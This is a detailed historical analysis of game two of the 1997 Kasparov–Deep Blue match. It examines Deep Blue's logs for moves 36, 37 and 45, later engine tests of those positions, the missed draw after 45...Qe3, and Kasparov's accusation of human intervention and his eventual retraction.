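The counter almost certainly runs in seconds. In the log for move 26, which Silver reprints, a time allowance of 221 seconds appears just after Kasparov's previous move, and the search stops with the counter at 234. If so, 37.Be4 took at most 3 minutes 19 seconds, close to the usual time for a move. It probably took less on Deep Blue's own clock, because the program seems to have predicted Kasparov's recapture and started searching for move 37 while he was still thinking. The entry for the eleventh iteration of that search contains the characters "ab", apparently from the operator typing in Kasparov's 36...axb5.

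Deep Blue's 15-minute think in game two seems to have come two moves before 37.Be4. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say that Deep Blue had been taking three to four minutes a move, then took fifteen before playing 35.Bxd6. The clock readings in the logs support this. Deep Blue had 85 minutes 39 seconds left after move 26 and 37 minutes 56 seconds after move 37, so it used 47 minutes 43 seconds on eleven moves. If move 35 took 15 minutes, move 36 almost seven (a figure discussed below) and move 37 a little over three, the other eight moves took just under three minutes each, which is about normal. If 37.Be4 had also taken 15 minutes, those eight moves would have averaged only 80 seconds.

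Deep Blue's search before 35.Bxd6 may have been the only one of the match to reach the panic time. The log for move 33 of game one, when Deep Blue had about 48 minutes left, includes the entry "PT=665", which probably means a panic time of 665 seconds. The same share of the roughly 63 minutes it had before 35.Bxd6 would be between 14 and 15 minutes. If this inference from two log entries is right, the long pause had an ordinary cause.

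Schaeffer and Plaat wrote soon after the match, before IBM published the logs, and they seem to have combined events from several moves. They say that the preferred move changed numerous times and that Deep Blue saw it was winning material, but in the log for move 37 the preferred move changes once, and the lines for Qb6 win no pawn. Their description fits move 36 better, when there were two pawns to take. They are right about the main event at move 37, when Qb6 failed low and Be4 replaced it.

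### The log for move 36

Less is known about the search behind 36.axb5. In a message to a computer chess forum, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reads the published log as showing that Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on the move. Mader does not quote the values, so other evidence is needed to work out how Deep Blue compared 36.axb5 with 36.Qb6.

Seven minutes is about twice the normal time for a move, which suggests that the search met one of the conditions for extra time. Deep Blue probably preferred 36.Qb6 at first, then lowered its score as the search reached Black's counterplay. Several other programs do this in the same position, though that doesn't prove that Deep Blue did.

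### What other programs play

Nunn wrote in his notes that most programs of the time, including Fritz and Hiarcs, went for the material "without hesitation" at move 36. He did not know why Deep Blue was different, and asked whether the cause was very deep analysis or some subtle programming.

People have since given the two positions to many other programs. Besides the tests by Mader, Silver and Hyatt, Dann Corbit ran Toga on move 36 in 2008 and posted the output in the forum thread *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*. Klein tried Rebel 8.0, a 1996 program, on move 37. In December 2021 he described the result in another forum thread, about game two, and Jouni Uski replied with an analysis by Stockfish 14.1. In the table, 1.00 is one pawn in White's favour. Programs count depth in different ways, so the depths are not directly comparable.

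| Position | Program | Tester | Length of search | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 36 | Fritz 9 | Mader | 21 hours, depth 24 | Qb6, 1.04 |
| Move 36 | Deep Shredder 9 | Mader | 47 hours, depth 29 | Qb6, 0.52 |
| Move 36 | Toga | Corbit | 1 hour 49 minutes, depth 26 | Qb6 at first; axb5 after 4 minutes 18 seconds, finally 0.80 |
| Move 36 | Komodo 8 | Silver | 2 minutes 15 seconds, depth 29 | axb5, 0.84 |
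| Move 37 | Rebel 8.0 | Klein | An hour or more | Qb6 at first, then Be4 |
| Move 37 | Crafty | Hyatt | 32 seconds, depth 23 | Qb6 at first; Be4 after 29 seconds, 0.70 |
| Move 37 | Stockfish 14.1 | Uski | Not stated | Be4, 2.28 (Qb6 0.64) |

Hyatt's test with his own program, Crafty, most closely matches IBM's log. Crafty scored 37.Qb6 at 1.13 after 22 plies. On the next iteration, six seconds into the search, the move failed low and its score settled at 0.51. Crafty then found Be4, which it scored at 0.70. Deep Blue went through the same sequence in 1997, more slowly and with lower scores. Crafty's result doesn't depend on trusting IBM's log, which became part of the later dispute.

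Klein tested whether an ordinary program from before the match could have found 37.Be4. Rebel at first ranked Qb6 well above its other choices and did not have Be4 among its four best moves, but it eventually switched to Be4. Klein writes in his book that this took a few hours, but in a forum post that it took one. Rebel was running on a modern computer inside DosBox, software that imitates an old PC. Klein admits that he did not work out how long this would have taken on 1996 hardware, and suggests anything from one hour to a hundred. The test therefore shows that a 1996 evaluation function could rank 37.Be4 first, but not that a home computer could have found the move in three minutes during the match.

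Klein also tried Fritz 5.32, a version of the program Kasparov had trained with, and it did not find 37.Be4. In his later book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov reports that the engine on his laptop slightly favours 37.Be4 after less than ten seconds.

Move 36 is harder to explain. At 130 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have examined about 55 billion positions in seven minutes. Fritz 9 examined about 75 billion and Deep Shredder 9 about 66 billion, and both still chose 36.Qb6 over Deep Blue's move. Mader found this suspicious because he assumed that the newer programs had better evaluations.

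The detailed output makes this much less odd. Fritz valued 36.Qb6 at 2.00 after 37 seconds, but at only 1.04 by the end. Its final line began 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4. White's queen goes to b6, leaves the pawn on a6 alone and returns to f2 before the bishop goes to e4. Fritz still chose 36.Qb6, but its line no longer used the move to win pawns and led to nearly the same position that Deep Blue reached. Deep Shredder's value fell from 1.39 to 0.52, and its last line also left the pawn on a6 alone.

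At depth 16, Toga gave 36.Qb6 a value of 1.74. The value fell to 0.87 at depth 17, when Toga's main line included 38.Qxa6 e4, followed by queen moves to e5 and h2. Three iterations later Toga switched to 36.axb5 and kept that choice for the rest of the test. Hyatt reports in the same thread that, in 24-hour searches, one version of Crafty chose 36.axb5 and another chose 36.Qb6. He says the choice depends on how a program weighs the safety of its king against a pawn. If two versions of one program can choose different moves, the difference between Deep Blue's choice and Fritz 9's is weak evidence of anything improper.

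Komodo 8 supports Deep Blue's move, 36.axb5, and Silver reports that Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6, two other leading engines of the time, also choose it. Komodo rates 36.Qb6 as good too, provided that White does not go on to take pawns. After 36.Qb6 Rd8 it recommends 37.Be4 and gives White 0.97 against the best defence, slightly more than the 0.84 it gives 36.axb5. This comparison assumes that Black replies with 36...Rd8, but Fritz, Deep Shredder and Toga all came to prefer 36...Qe7, which defends the bishop and prepares to support ...e4.

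Komodo also suggests a queen exchange in the line that the grandmasters predicted. After 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8, it offers the exchange with 38.Qc6 instead of taking the second pawn with 38.Qxa6, and evaluates the position at 1.82 in White's favor. Black can then recapture on b5 to level the material, but without queens Black has no attack on White's king. Komodo rates preventing this counterplay above winning the extra pawn.

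At move 37 the gap is much wider for a strong modern engine than it was for Deep Blue. Stockfish 14.1 rates 37.Be4 at 2.28 and 37.Qb6 at only 0.64, with 38...Ra8 as part of Black's defence. Even so, 37.Qb6 may still win against some defences. Corbit followed one line in which all the rooks and queens come off, and ran the engine Rybka 3 on the resulting endgame for 50 hours. It evaluated the position as 3.5 pawns in White's favour. But Black can avoid that endgame, and keeps the queens on in Stockfish's main line.

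A week after the match, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue had refused "a position that had a decisive short-term advantage" and had shown a human sense of danger. At move 37, Deep Blue's search had found no such advantage. Its highest value for Qb6 was 55, in a line that won no pawn, and that value fell by 23 points when it searched one ply deeper. At move 36, Deep Blue could have won two pawns, but the programs that initially chose 36.Qb6 cut its value by half or more once they had searched Black's replies far enough. Deep Blue could decline the pawns at both moves because a deeper search made another move score higher, as in the earlier example of a program that left a pawn alone.

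## Game two: the resignation in a position thought to be drawn

By move 40 of game two, White's queen was deep in Black's position, and Kasparov could only answer threats. Deep Blue then moved its rook from a1 to a8 with check, and at move 43 it played Qc6, offering to exchange queens. Kasparov replied with a check, 43...Qb6+, and Deep Blue moved its king from g1 to f1. Kasparov then attacked the white rook with 44...Rb8. Deep Blue moved it to a6, where it attacked Black's queen, and Kasparov resigned.

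| | White (Deep Blue) | Black (Kasparov) |
|---|---|---|
| King | f1 | f7 |
| Queen | c6 | b6 |
| Rook | a6 | b8 |
| Bishop | e4 | d6 |
| Pawns | b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 | b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

Material is level, but the obvious reply, 45...Qxc6, loses. After 46.dxc6 White has a passed pawn two steps from promotion, guarded by the rook. Keene (1997) explains in *How Kasparov lost* that White then brings the bishop to e6 and the rook to a7 and pushes the pawn, which costs Black at least a piece. He adds that the queen exchange "seems forced".

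The Independent's *Kasparov beaten as Deep Blue draws level* describes Kasparov as content after three hours, then reduced to aimless shuffling and shaking his head in frustration. He left the room calmly and did not appear at the press conference. Foo's radio story, in which he storms off the stage, contradicts this report from the time.

### The saving line

Black could have avoided exchanging queens with 45...Qe3, which attacks White's bishop on e4 and brings the queen close to White's king, but leaves his own bishop on d6 undefended. After 46.Qxd6 White is a bishop ahead and attacks the rook on b8. Black replies 46...Re8, a quiet move that saves the rook and defends the pawn on e5. White's bishop is still under attack, and White's king has little protection from checks.

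If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, Hartston's column of 7 May gives 47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+. As long as the king keeps moving between g1 and h2, the queen can keep checking from c1 and f4.

A computer analysing the position found a better try for White, 47.h4. This lets Black take the bishop but gives White's king a square on h3, out of reach of the checks. Hartston writes that 47...Qxe4 then loses to 48.Ra7+ Kf8 49.Qd7, because Black no longer has a perpetual check. Further analysis found that Black can answer with 47...h5. White's pawn no longer guards g4 because it has left h3, and Black's pawn on h5 now guards that square, so Black's queen can give a check there many moves later that saves the game.

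Keene reaches a draw another way. In his sample line Black does take the bishop, but answers 48.Ra7+ with 48...Kg8 and plays ...h5 only at move 54. The purpose of ...h5 is the same, to protect a check on g4.

Chess players on the internet found 45...Qe3 quickly. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a newsgroup message by Bill Doyle, "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!", dated 4 May, the day of the game. Hyatt recalled in the 2009 forum thread about game two that he and several others spent all night using every computer they had to convince people that the position was drawn.

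According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine, to tell him about the draw. When they showed him the move, he thought for five minutes before conceding that he had missed it. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position. He also came to treat Deep Blue's oversight as evidence against IBM, arguing that a machine able to find 37.Be4 could not have missed the draw.

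On 6 May, during game three, C.J. Tan of the Deep Blue team came on stage and announced the machine's own evaluation. Hartston reports that the team had given Deep Blue the position after 45...Qe3, and that after several minutes it scored the move as a draw.

### Why Deep Blue allowed it

Deep Blue's log for move 45, which Silver reprints, lists 45.Ra6 as the preferred move at ten, eleven and twelve plies, with values of 158, 156 and 162. Every principal variation begins 45...Qxc6 46.dxc6 and goes on to win the pawn on b5. Since the search looks for Black's best reply, it must have scored 45...Qe3, the move that was supposed to draw, as no better for Black than trading queens, with White at least a pawn and a half ahead.

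A search that stops too early would produce this mistake, because after 46.Qxd6 White has an extra bishop. The program has to follow the checks until they repeat, or until Black wins the bishop back, to find that the bishop isn't worth much. In Hartston's line with 47.Bf3, the position first repeats on the 14th ply, counting 45.Ra6 as the first. Deep Blue extended its search along forcing lines and may well have searched that far. But it would also have had to find Black's defence to 47.h4, and Keene's sample line after that move runs to 24 plies before the perpetual check starts.

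Schaeffer and Plaat put the draw slightly beyond the search horizon, "just a few more ply" away. Hyatt makes it sound much further. He recalls that at least two programs, including Crafty, scored 45...Qe3 as a draw, but only after running for almost 24 hours. The two descriptions are compatible, since Deep Blue was far faster than the computers Hyatt could use. When the team tested 45...Qe3, Deep Blue also started two plies further into the line and had several minutes for Black's position alone. During the game, its time counter for 45.Ra6 stopped at 192 seconds. (A reader commenting on Silver's article remembered a suspicious pause of 10 or 12 minutes, which the log does not support.)

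Uri Blass, a regular in the same forum, objected that the program did not need to see the draw, only that 45...Qe3 left White with less than he could get from another 45th move. Blass guesses that Deep Blue's evaluation overvalued a bishop against pawns. White did have better moves. Silver names 45.Ra1 as correct, and later analysts have preferred 45.Qxb6 or 45.Qd7+.

Deep Blue may also have erred one move earlier. Jens Bæk Nielsen scored the games by computer in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* (2012) and counted 44.Kf1 as an error of 0.63 pawns. He gave the better move as Kg1, which must be a slip, since the king was already on g1. Blass says that good programs choose 44.Kh1 after a long search. Hyatt thought that programs did not understand the position and that their choice of square was luck.

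### Whether the draw holds up

In 1997 the draw was treated as settled, but later analysis makes it much less clear. The published lines all continue 45...Qe3 46.Qxd6 Re8, and White's important choice comes at move 47. White can play 47.Qc7+ Re7 48.Qc6 instead of saving the bishop or playing 47.h4.

This gives the bishop back. After 48...Qxe4 White pushes 49.d6, which attacks the rook on e7 and opens the diagonal between the queens. Black has to move the queen with check, for example 49...Qd3+ 50.Kg1 Re8. Then 51.Ra1 returns the rook to cover the first rank, where many of the checks came from. Each side has a queen, a rook and six pawns, but White has a passed pawn on d6, and Black's pawn on b5 is weak.

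Dann Corbit ran the engine Rybka 3 on the final position for ten hours in September 2009. For the first few seconds, Rybka's top choice was the losing queen exchange. It then switched to 45...Qe3, and at depth 13 it evaluated White as only 0.17 of a pawn ahead, which is close to a draw. By depth 17, Rybka's main line included 47.Qc7+ and 48.Qc6, and White's lead was 0.75 of a pawn. It stayed near that level for the rest of the test.

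Karbuncle, a reader of Silver's article, made the same objection in 2014. Silver had written that 45...Qe3 would have saved the game, and cited Komodo 8's evaluation of 0.40 in White's favour at depth 18, with a main line that included 47.h4 h5. Karbuncle replied that Komodo finds White's improvement by depth 25. He concluded that there was no forced perpetual check, and that Kasparov could have hoped at best for a queen-and-rook ending a pawn down.

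A player who is a pawn down can still draw, and in 2017 several people tried to play the position out in a forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Lyudmil Tsvetkov played White against Rodolfo Leoni and Ignacio Santos, with no time limit and with takebacks allowed. Both games followed the line with 48.Qc6 and ended in draws, one after a rook ending and the other after a pawn ending.

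Tsvetkov still maintained that the position was a win for White, arguing that White wins in about 90 per cent of the lines. He posted a Stockfish analysis that put White about ten pawns ahead in the pawn ending. Santos replied that Tsvetkov had set up the wrong position, and posted his own Stockfish analysis, which gave 0.00. The 90 per cent figure may describe Black's practical chances fairly well, but a position is drawn if Black has one adequate defence, however many other moves lose.

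| Year | Analysis | Result after 45...Qe3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, several minutes (Hartston) | Draw |
| 1997 | Crafty and another program, almost 24 hours (Hyatt) | Draw |
| 2009 | Rybka 3, depth 27 (Corbit) | White ahead by 0.77 |
| 2014 | Komodo 8, depth 18 (Silver) | White ahead by 0.40 |
| 2017 | Two lines played out (Tsvetkov and opponents) | Both drawn |

The assessment of the position has changed since 1997. White can avoid the perpetual check that was widely discussed that week and keep some advantage. The position is probably still a draw with best play, since such an advantage is often not enough to win with so few pieces left, but nobody has proved it. Blass thinks the programs that reported a draw in 1997 did so only because material was equal. He offered to play White against Hyatt by correspondence, though he wasn't sure he would win. The Chessprogramming wiki now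 calls the position "possibly drawn", which seems about right.

Kasparov's resignation was a mistake on any of these views, because 45...Qe3 was much better than the exchange and would have given him real chances of drawing, though the draw was not certain.

### Why Kasparov did not look for it

Campbell suggested to Foo that Kasparov might have found the draw but was overestimating Deep Blue and assumed that it could not make a mistake that would allow one. Campbell added that he did not know whether this was true and that only Kasparov could say. Foo's story links the overestimate to the rook move in game one, which Kasparov's team had tried to explain as the result of a very deep calculation.

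Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide and publicist for 14 years, gave Foo a similar account of the resignation but traced it to a different game. He said Kasparov denied that the rook move had affected him at all. According to Greengard, the shock came in game two, when Deep Blue ignored Kasparov's bait and played a very strong move, which left Kasparov unsure what kind of opponent he had. When he had a chance to draw, he thought "no way the computer would allow that". Against a human, Greengard said, you would suppose that the other player might have miscalculated, and try for the draw.

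Observers had said similar things in May 1997, long before anyone outside IBM knew about the bug. Within two weeks of the game, Keene wrote that Kasparov had let the machine's calculating ability awe him, and gave the resignation as his example. A column in The Independent said Kasparov was too demoralised to spot the draw.

A simpler explanation is that the move was very hard to find, and it would have been about as hard against a human opponent. Kasparov had been defending a cramped position for more than three hours, the day after another long game. To see that 45...Qe3 works, he had to consider giving up a bishop, find a quiet rook move while a piece behind, and then calculate checks against several defences. Hartston writes that the draw emerged only some hours after the game, although the press room was full of grandmasters, who had no reason to resign and could move the pieces about.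 Even after his team showed him the first move, Kasparov needed five minutes to accept that the position was drawn.

The difficulty of the line does not quite explain why he resigned when he did. He was probably not short of time, since Deep Blue had gained time after move 40 and Kasparov played under the same time limit. A player who believes he is lost also risks nothing by trying 45...Qe3 without calculating it to the end. But grandmasters often resign hopeless positions, and Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Kasparov, with no counterchances, was just waiting for the end like everyone else. If he never noticed 45...Qe3, he would have seen no reason to play on.

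Greengard's account is better evidence than Campbell's, because he knew Kasparov well and had spoken to him about the story. But Greengard was reporting Kasparov's own words only in denying that the rook move mattered. His account of the resignation may be his own reconstruction. The difficulty of the line is probably enough to explain why Kasparov missed the draw, though his respect for Deep Blue may also have made him stop looking sooner. If it did, that respect more likely came from the strong play he had just faced in game two than from the rook move in game one. Only Campbell's side of the story connects that move with the resignation.

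## The charge of human intervention, the logs and Kasparov's retraction

On 5 May Kasparov's team told him about the draw he had missed in game two. The next day, after drawing game three, he went down to the auditorium to take questions and talked about game two instead. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he even suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He kept repeating that he knew how computers played, and he could not see how the same computer could find 37.Be4 and then miss an easy draw eight moves later.

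His best-known remark comes from the same session. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*, an article that appeared in Portuguese later that month, that someone asked Kasparov whether he suspected human intervention at the critical moments. Kasparov answered that it reminded him of the goal Diego Maradona scored against England in 1986, and added, "He said it was the hand of God." Maradona had knocked the ball in with his fist, and the referee had missed it. The comparison implies that a human had intervened unfairly and the officials had failed to see it, though Kasparov did not say so directly. A New York Times article of 18 May, *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), leaves out Maradona and says only that Kasparov attributed one move to "the hand of God", so people who read only this version could have mistaken the accusation for an expression of awe.

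*Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, Fine's report for MSNBC, describes Kasparov hinting at human intervention as early as the day of game two. This is doubtful, since he did not appear at that evening's press conference. But by 7 May the suggestion of cheating dominated press coverage, and Campbell admitted that he was livid about it.

### From hints to an open charge

Game five ended in a draw on 10 May. Kasparov stayed in the playing room to protest and demanded that the arbiter seal Deep Blue's log so he could examine it after the match. He then told the audience that he was afraid of the machine because "it makes decisions that still cannot be made by any computer". The audience gave him a long ovation and booed the Deep Blue team. This deeply upset Hsu, according to a reference article published by EBSCO.

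At the press conference after game six, reporters asked Kasparov whether he was accusing IBM of cheating. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997), in the New York Times, quotes him as answering, "I have no idea what's happening behind the curtain." He allowed that it might have been an outstanding accomplishment by the computer. *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997), in the Washington Post, reports him saying that some things in the match were well beyond his understanding, and that there was probably no way to prove that Deep Blue was choosing any given move. He did not say yes in either answer, but he also said that when a corporation with unlimited resources wants to beat someone, "there are many ways to achieve the result".

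Press reports differ on what Kasparov said that evening. The Post quotes him complaining of IBM's "zeal to beat Garry Kasparov", The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Demolishes Chess Champion* prints "one zeal", and MSNBC's reporter heard "1-0 to beat Garry Kasparov". The London Times story that Gherrity copied into his newsgroup message carried the headline "Defeated Kasparov accuses machine of cheating", which is stronger than any of Kasparov's quoted answers.

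He was blunter in an interview with the New York Times on 16 May. He said that he had met something he could not explain and that people turn to religion in such cases. He then said, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation." This is probably the fairest summary of his position that month. He thought human help was the most likely explanation, but said that IBM could still change his mind.

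His essay for Time magazine, dated 26 May, reads quite differently. Kasparov, in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, praised the machine for "showing a very human sense of danger" in game two and wrote that the moment could earn IBM's team a Nobel Prize. The essay contains no charge of cheating. It does contain the premises of one. He wrote that no other program in the world had yet evaluated the position correctly. He also found it remarkable that IBM could change the program between games, when any such change normally needs weeks of testing for bugs. (He had a point about testing. As the rook move in game one showed, the team had not got rid of all its bugs.)

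Kasparov made the charge outright in August, at a two-hour press conference in the Croatian resort of Makarska. Hina (1997), the Croatian news agency, reported that he called the match "a fraud" and said that four grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, Joel Benjamin, Nick de Firmian and John Fedorowicz, had interfered in it. He said 37.Be4 had convinced him that people were occasionally influencing the machine's choices. Translation may have altered his wording, but the report is detailed enough to leave little doubt about what he meant.

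Neither of the new details Kasparov gave in Makarska is good evidence of human intervention. The four grandmasters were the advisers whom the New York Times had named in May, along with the work each had done for IBM before the match, so the list shows only who could have helped. He also said that Deep Blue had taken 13 minutes at critical moments, against a normal three, but in game two it took that long before 35.Bxd6, not before 37.Be4.

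### The case for human help

Kasparov's argument was stronger than his presentation of it. Every program he knew would have gone after the pawns, and Nunn confirms in his notes that most programs of the time would have done so at move 36. Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, had also tested the whole match on Fritz. He told the New York Times that Fritz found 80 per cent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the others after six or eight hours. It never found about 1 per cent, even when he and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. Deep Blue made some 260 moves in the match, so 1 per cent is two or three moves. If more computing time could not produce those moves, something else must have, and a strong human player was an obvious candidate.

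The missed draw also seemed to suggest human intervention. A machine was expected to calculate perfectly but judge positions badly. In game two Deep Blue judged the position very well and then missed what Kasparov, after the match, called "simple perpetual check", a pattern one would expect from a human grandmaster.

Cheating would also have required little help. A reader named Bertman, commenting on Silver's 2015 article about game two, called the charge absurd because no grandmaster could have beaten Kasparov by picking moves for the machine. Another reader, Frits Fritschy, replied that an operator who could see the machine's analysis could push it in a certain direction now and then and leave the rest to the search. In Deep Blue's log, the evaluations of its two best moves at move 37 differ by only five hundredths of a pawn, so a slight push would have been enough.

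IBM also had a motive. Schaeffer and Plaat report that its share price rose by more than $4 after game two and by more than $10 over the match, and that IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million. The company had also not been fully open about its helpers. According to Fine, the New York Times reported on the day of game six that IBM had hired additional grandmasters and had denied their assistance. Kasparov said afterwards, half joking, that there might be more players on the bench who were "too shy to show up".

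### The programmers' reply

Computer chess programmers thought that Deep Blue's search depth explained both 37.Be4 and the missed draw. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the trouble with 37.Qb6 lay within its search horizon and the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond. Some of their details about move 37 turned out to be wrong, but their main point holds, and Deep Blue could easily search far enough to get that move right.

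This removes the contradiction that troubled Kasparov. He had assumed that anyone able to see the danger at move 37 must be able to see the draw at move 45, but seeing the draw required looking much further ahead. Strong human players had missed it too, so the oversight is weak evidence of whether a human or a machine chose the move.

Friedel's test with Fritz also could not rule out speed as the explanation, because six or eight hours was too short. The New York Times described Fritz as 1,000 times less powerful than Deep Blue. At that ratio, eight hours of Fritz's time corresponds to about 29 seconds of Deep Blue's, and a full three-minute search would have taken Fritz 50 hours. Deep Blue itself still ranked Qb6 first after 33 seconds on move 37. The comparison is rough because the two programs searched and evaluated differently, and the article does not list the moves Fritz failed to find.

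Deep Blue's evaluation still had to give the quiet moves a good score, so search depth alone does not explain them. Benjamin explained part of this in the same article, next to Kasparov's request for an explanation. He had noticed that whenever Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a file for a rook, it did so too early. This led to the rule that gives a rook partial credit before its file opens, which mattered in game two. Friedel told the newspaper that the secret was "the programming" and said he would like to have it for Fritz.

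The reply shows that Deep Blue could have chosen its moves without help, but the programmers outside IBM could not confirm that it had, because they had no more access to the machine room on 4 May than Kasparov did.

### What could have settled it

Three kinds of check were available in 1997. The simplest was a log that left IBM's control at once. If Deep Blue had printed its record move by move and an arbiter had sealed the pages before the next move, nobody could have rewritten them later. IBM agreed to something like this only after game five, six days too late for game two. According to Chandrasekaran, IBM said it would place a copy of the logs with a neutral party, and Fine adds that it did not promise to let Kasparov see them.

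A neutral observer sitting with the machine and its operators would have made interference much harder. The observer would have needed to understand the system, since a typed command might look like routine maintenance, and someone would also have had to check the machine's outside connections. One of Silver's readers complained that IBM had not even put a camera in the room. The match did have outside officials, from the Association for Computing Machinery, so Kasparov was exaggerating when he wrote in Time that IBM was player, organiser, sponsor and arbitrator at once. But Schaeffer and Plaat, who thought little of his accusation, granted that IBM was paying all the impartial people.

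The third check would have been to give Deep Blue the same position again in front of witnesses. IBM had no objection in principle to testing positions from the match, as its test of 45...Qe3 during game three showed. But it never publicly tested moves 36 and 37, and a reader posting as Deep_Port was still criticizing the company for this in 2015.

For a replay, the team would have had to restore the version of the program that played game two and allow for variation in Deep Blue's search between runs. The margin between the two moves was so small that a single run ending in 37.Qb6 would have proved nothing, although Kasparov would surely have used it to support his charge. Ten or twenty runs would have been far more informative. If a good share of them had produced 37.Be4, the move would have needed little further explanation.

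### The history of the logs

IBM's answers about the logs changed several times, and reports of the same press conference differ. On 11 May Chandrasekaran understood that IBM would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public, but that portions "might eventually" appear in scientific journals. Weber understood Tan to be promising to publish them soon. IBM eventually released the logs, but only after it had taken the machine out of service, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

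| Date | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1997 | Kasparov demands a seal on the log of game five; IBM agrees to leave copies with a neutral party | Chabris, Chandrasekaran |
| 11 May | IBM declines to hand over the logs; Tan speaks of publishing them later | Chandrasekaran, Weber |
| Soon after the match | IBM gives Kasparov's side the log of game two; his spokesman says it lacks the information they need | Chabris |
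| 26 May | Kasparov writes that he has not received "the complete printouts" | Kasparov |
| 14 August | Kasparov says that IBM has still not sent the printout it promised | Hina |
| Later, no exact date | IBM puts the logs on its website | Silver's readers, The Conversation |

IBM did not destroy the logs, contrary to a popular story that one of Silver's readers believed. Kasparov's side received the log of game two soon after the match, so the popular claim that he waited years to see anything from that game is also wrong. His later complaints concern the complete record.

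Benjamin gave IBM's side in February 2015, in comments posted under his name on Silver's article. He conceded that IBM had been slow to release the logs, but said that Kasparov saw them immediately after the match and then "coyly remarked" that IBM must show them to the world. Benjamin had received copies in 1997. He wrote that IBM had not thought publication mattered because only conspiracy theorists cared, and he asked why the company should have to prove a negative. He also dismissed the idea that the team had changed piece values during a game. It had made some changes between games, as the rules allowed.

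Indifference is a believable reason for a large company to neglect a few hundred pages of computer output, but less so during the week of the match, when Kasparov was asking for those pages at press conferences and newspapers were writing about cheating. By then IBM must have known that the logs mattered. It may have wanted to keep Deep Blue's evaluations from an opponent it still had to play, which would have been a good reason only until the match ended on 11 May, unless IBM was seriously considering a third match.

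Benjamin's strongest point is that the logs show each move as Deep Blue's preferred choice just before the machine played it. This should hold for game two, but not for 44...Rd1 in game one if Hsu and Campbell are right about the bug.

Deep_Port objected that IBM could have added the right entries before printing. This is possible with any record that only one party holds, and the text of a log can't rule it out. But a forger would have had to make the values, times and clock readings consistent, and the easiest way to get convincing values for 37.Be4 would have been to let Deep Blue search the position. If Deep Blue then chose the move itself, IBM would not have needed to forge anything.

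Even a genuine log is incomplete. Deep Blue searched billions of positions for each move but printed only the main line because, as Tan told Scientific American in 1996, it was hard even to record so many. This may be why Kasparov's spokesman found the log insufficient. A list of moves and values also might not reveal that someone had interfered only with the clock. Deep Blue would have played 37.Qb6 if it had stopped searching after a minute. But the time it took was close to normal, so there is no sign that anyone extended the search to get a better move.

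Chabris writes that almost all independent observers, and the match's official appeals committee, considered the charge of human intervention unfounded. The American grandmaster Patrick Wolff, who watched game six, told the Post that it was "nonsense" and that Kasparov was making excuses. Others criticised IBM without endorsing the charge. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project had begun, told Fine that it was highly unusual to develop a research project "under such a cloak of secrecy".

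### No third match

Kasparov immediately asked for a third match, which would have been another way to test the machine. In his Time essay, he proposed ten games over 20 days that autumn, with the winner taking the whole prize and someone other than IBM organising the match. He also asked to see, before the match, the logs of ten games played by Deep Blue against a neutral opponent with his own representative present. This condition would have supplied much of the evidence missing in May.

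On 11 May, Tan said that IBM would consider a third match. A week later the team would not commit to one, and the Associated Press' *Kasparov Wants Rematch With Ibm* described the company as less than enthusiastic. Hoane said there were "a lot of great chess players". By October IBM had turned Kasparov down. Keene's *Blue funk* (1997) quotes its spokesperson: "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on."

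Benjamin said IBM refused another match because it had nothing to gain. That seems right as a matter of business, since a second victory would have brought less publicity than the first, and a defeat would have spoiled it. But IBM would have had the same reason to refuse whether or not anyone had helped the machine, so the refusal is little evidence about game two.

Reports of what became of Deep Blue disagree. In October 1997 Keene wrote that IBM had assigned it to analysing financial, investment and medical data. Benjamin says IBM dismantled it to use the expensive machine for something else. IOL's *On this day* says its two towers soon became museum pieces, while Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's 2017 book, says IBM "trashed" it. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the host computer was an IBM product with many uses, while the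 480 chess chips could only play chess. IBM could have retired the chess machine, reused some of the general-purpose hardware and given cabinets to museums. Whatever the order of events, nobody could afterwards repeat game two on the machine that had played it.

### The change of mind

The documentary *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine* (2003), which Kasparov's website includes in *Man vs Machine*, repeated the suspicion for a wider audience. One of Silver's readers recalls Kasparov saying in the film that he repeatedly asked for the logs, and that IBM kept agreeing and then refusing. Writing twelve years after the film's release, the reader still thought the public might never know whether IBM's grandmasters had influenced game two. In the same discussion, Benjamin called the affair "a truly embarrassing episode for Kasparov" and added, "I'm still waiting for an apology."

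The first sign of a retraction came another two years later, in December 2016, when Kasparov spoke to the writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast. Friedel (2016), in *Kasparov on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported the conversation for the chess news site ChessBase. Kasparov said that while writing a book he had analysed the games with modern computers and done some soul-searching, and "I changed my conclusions". He was not writing "any love letters to IBM", but he now respected the Deep Blue team more and thought less of both his own play in the match and Deep Blue's.

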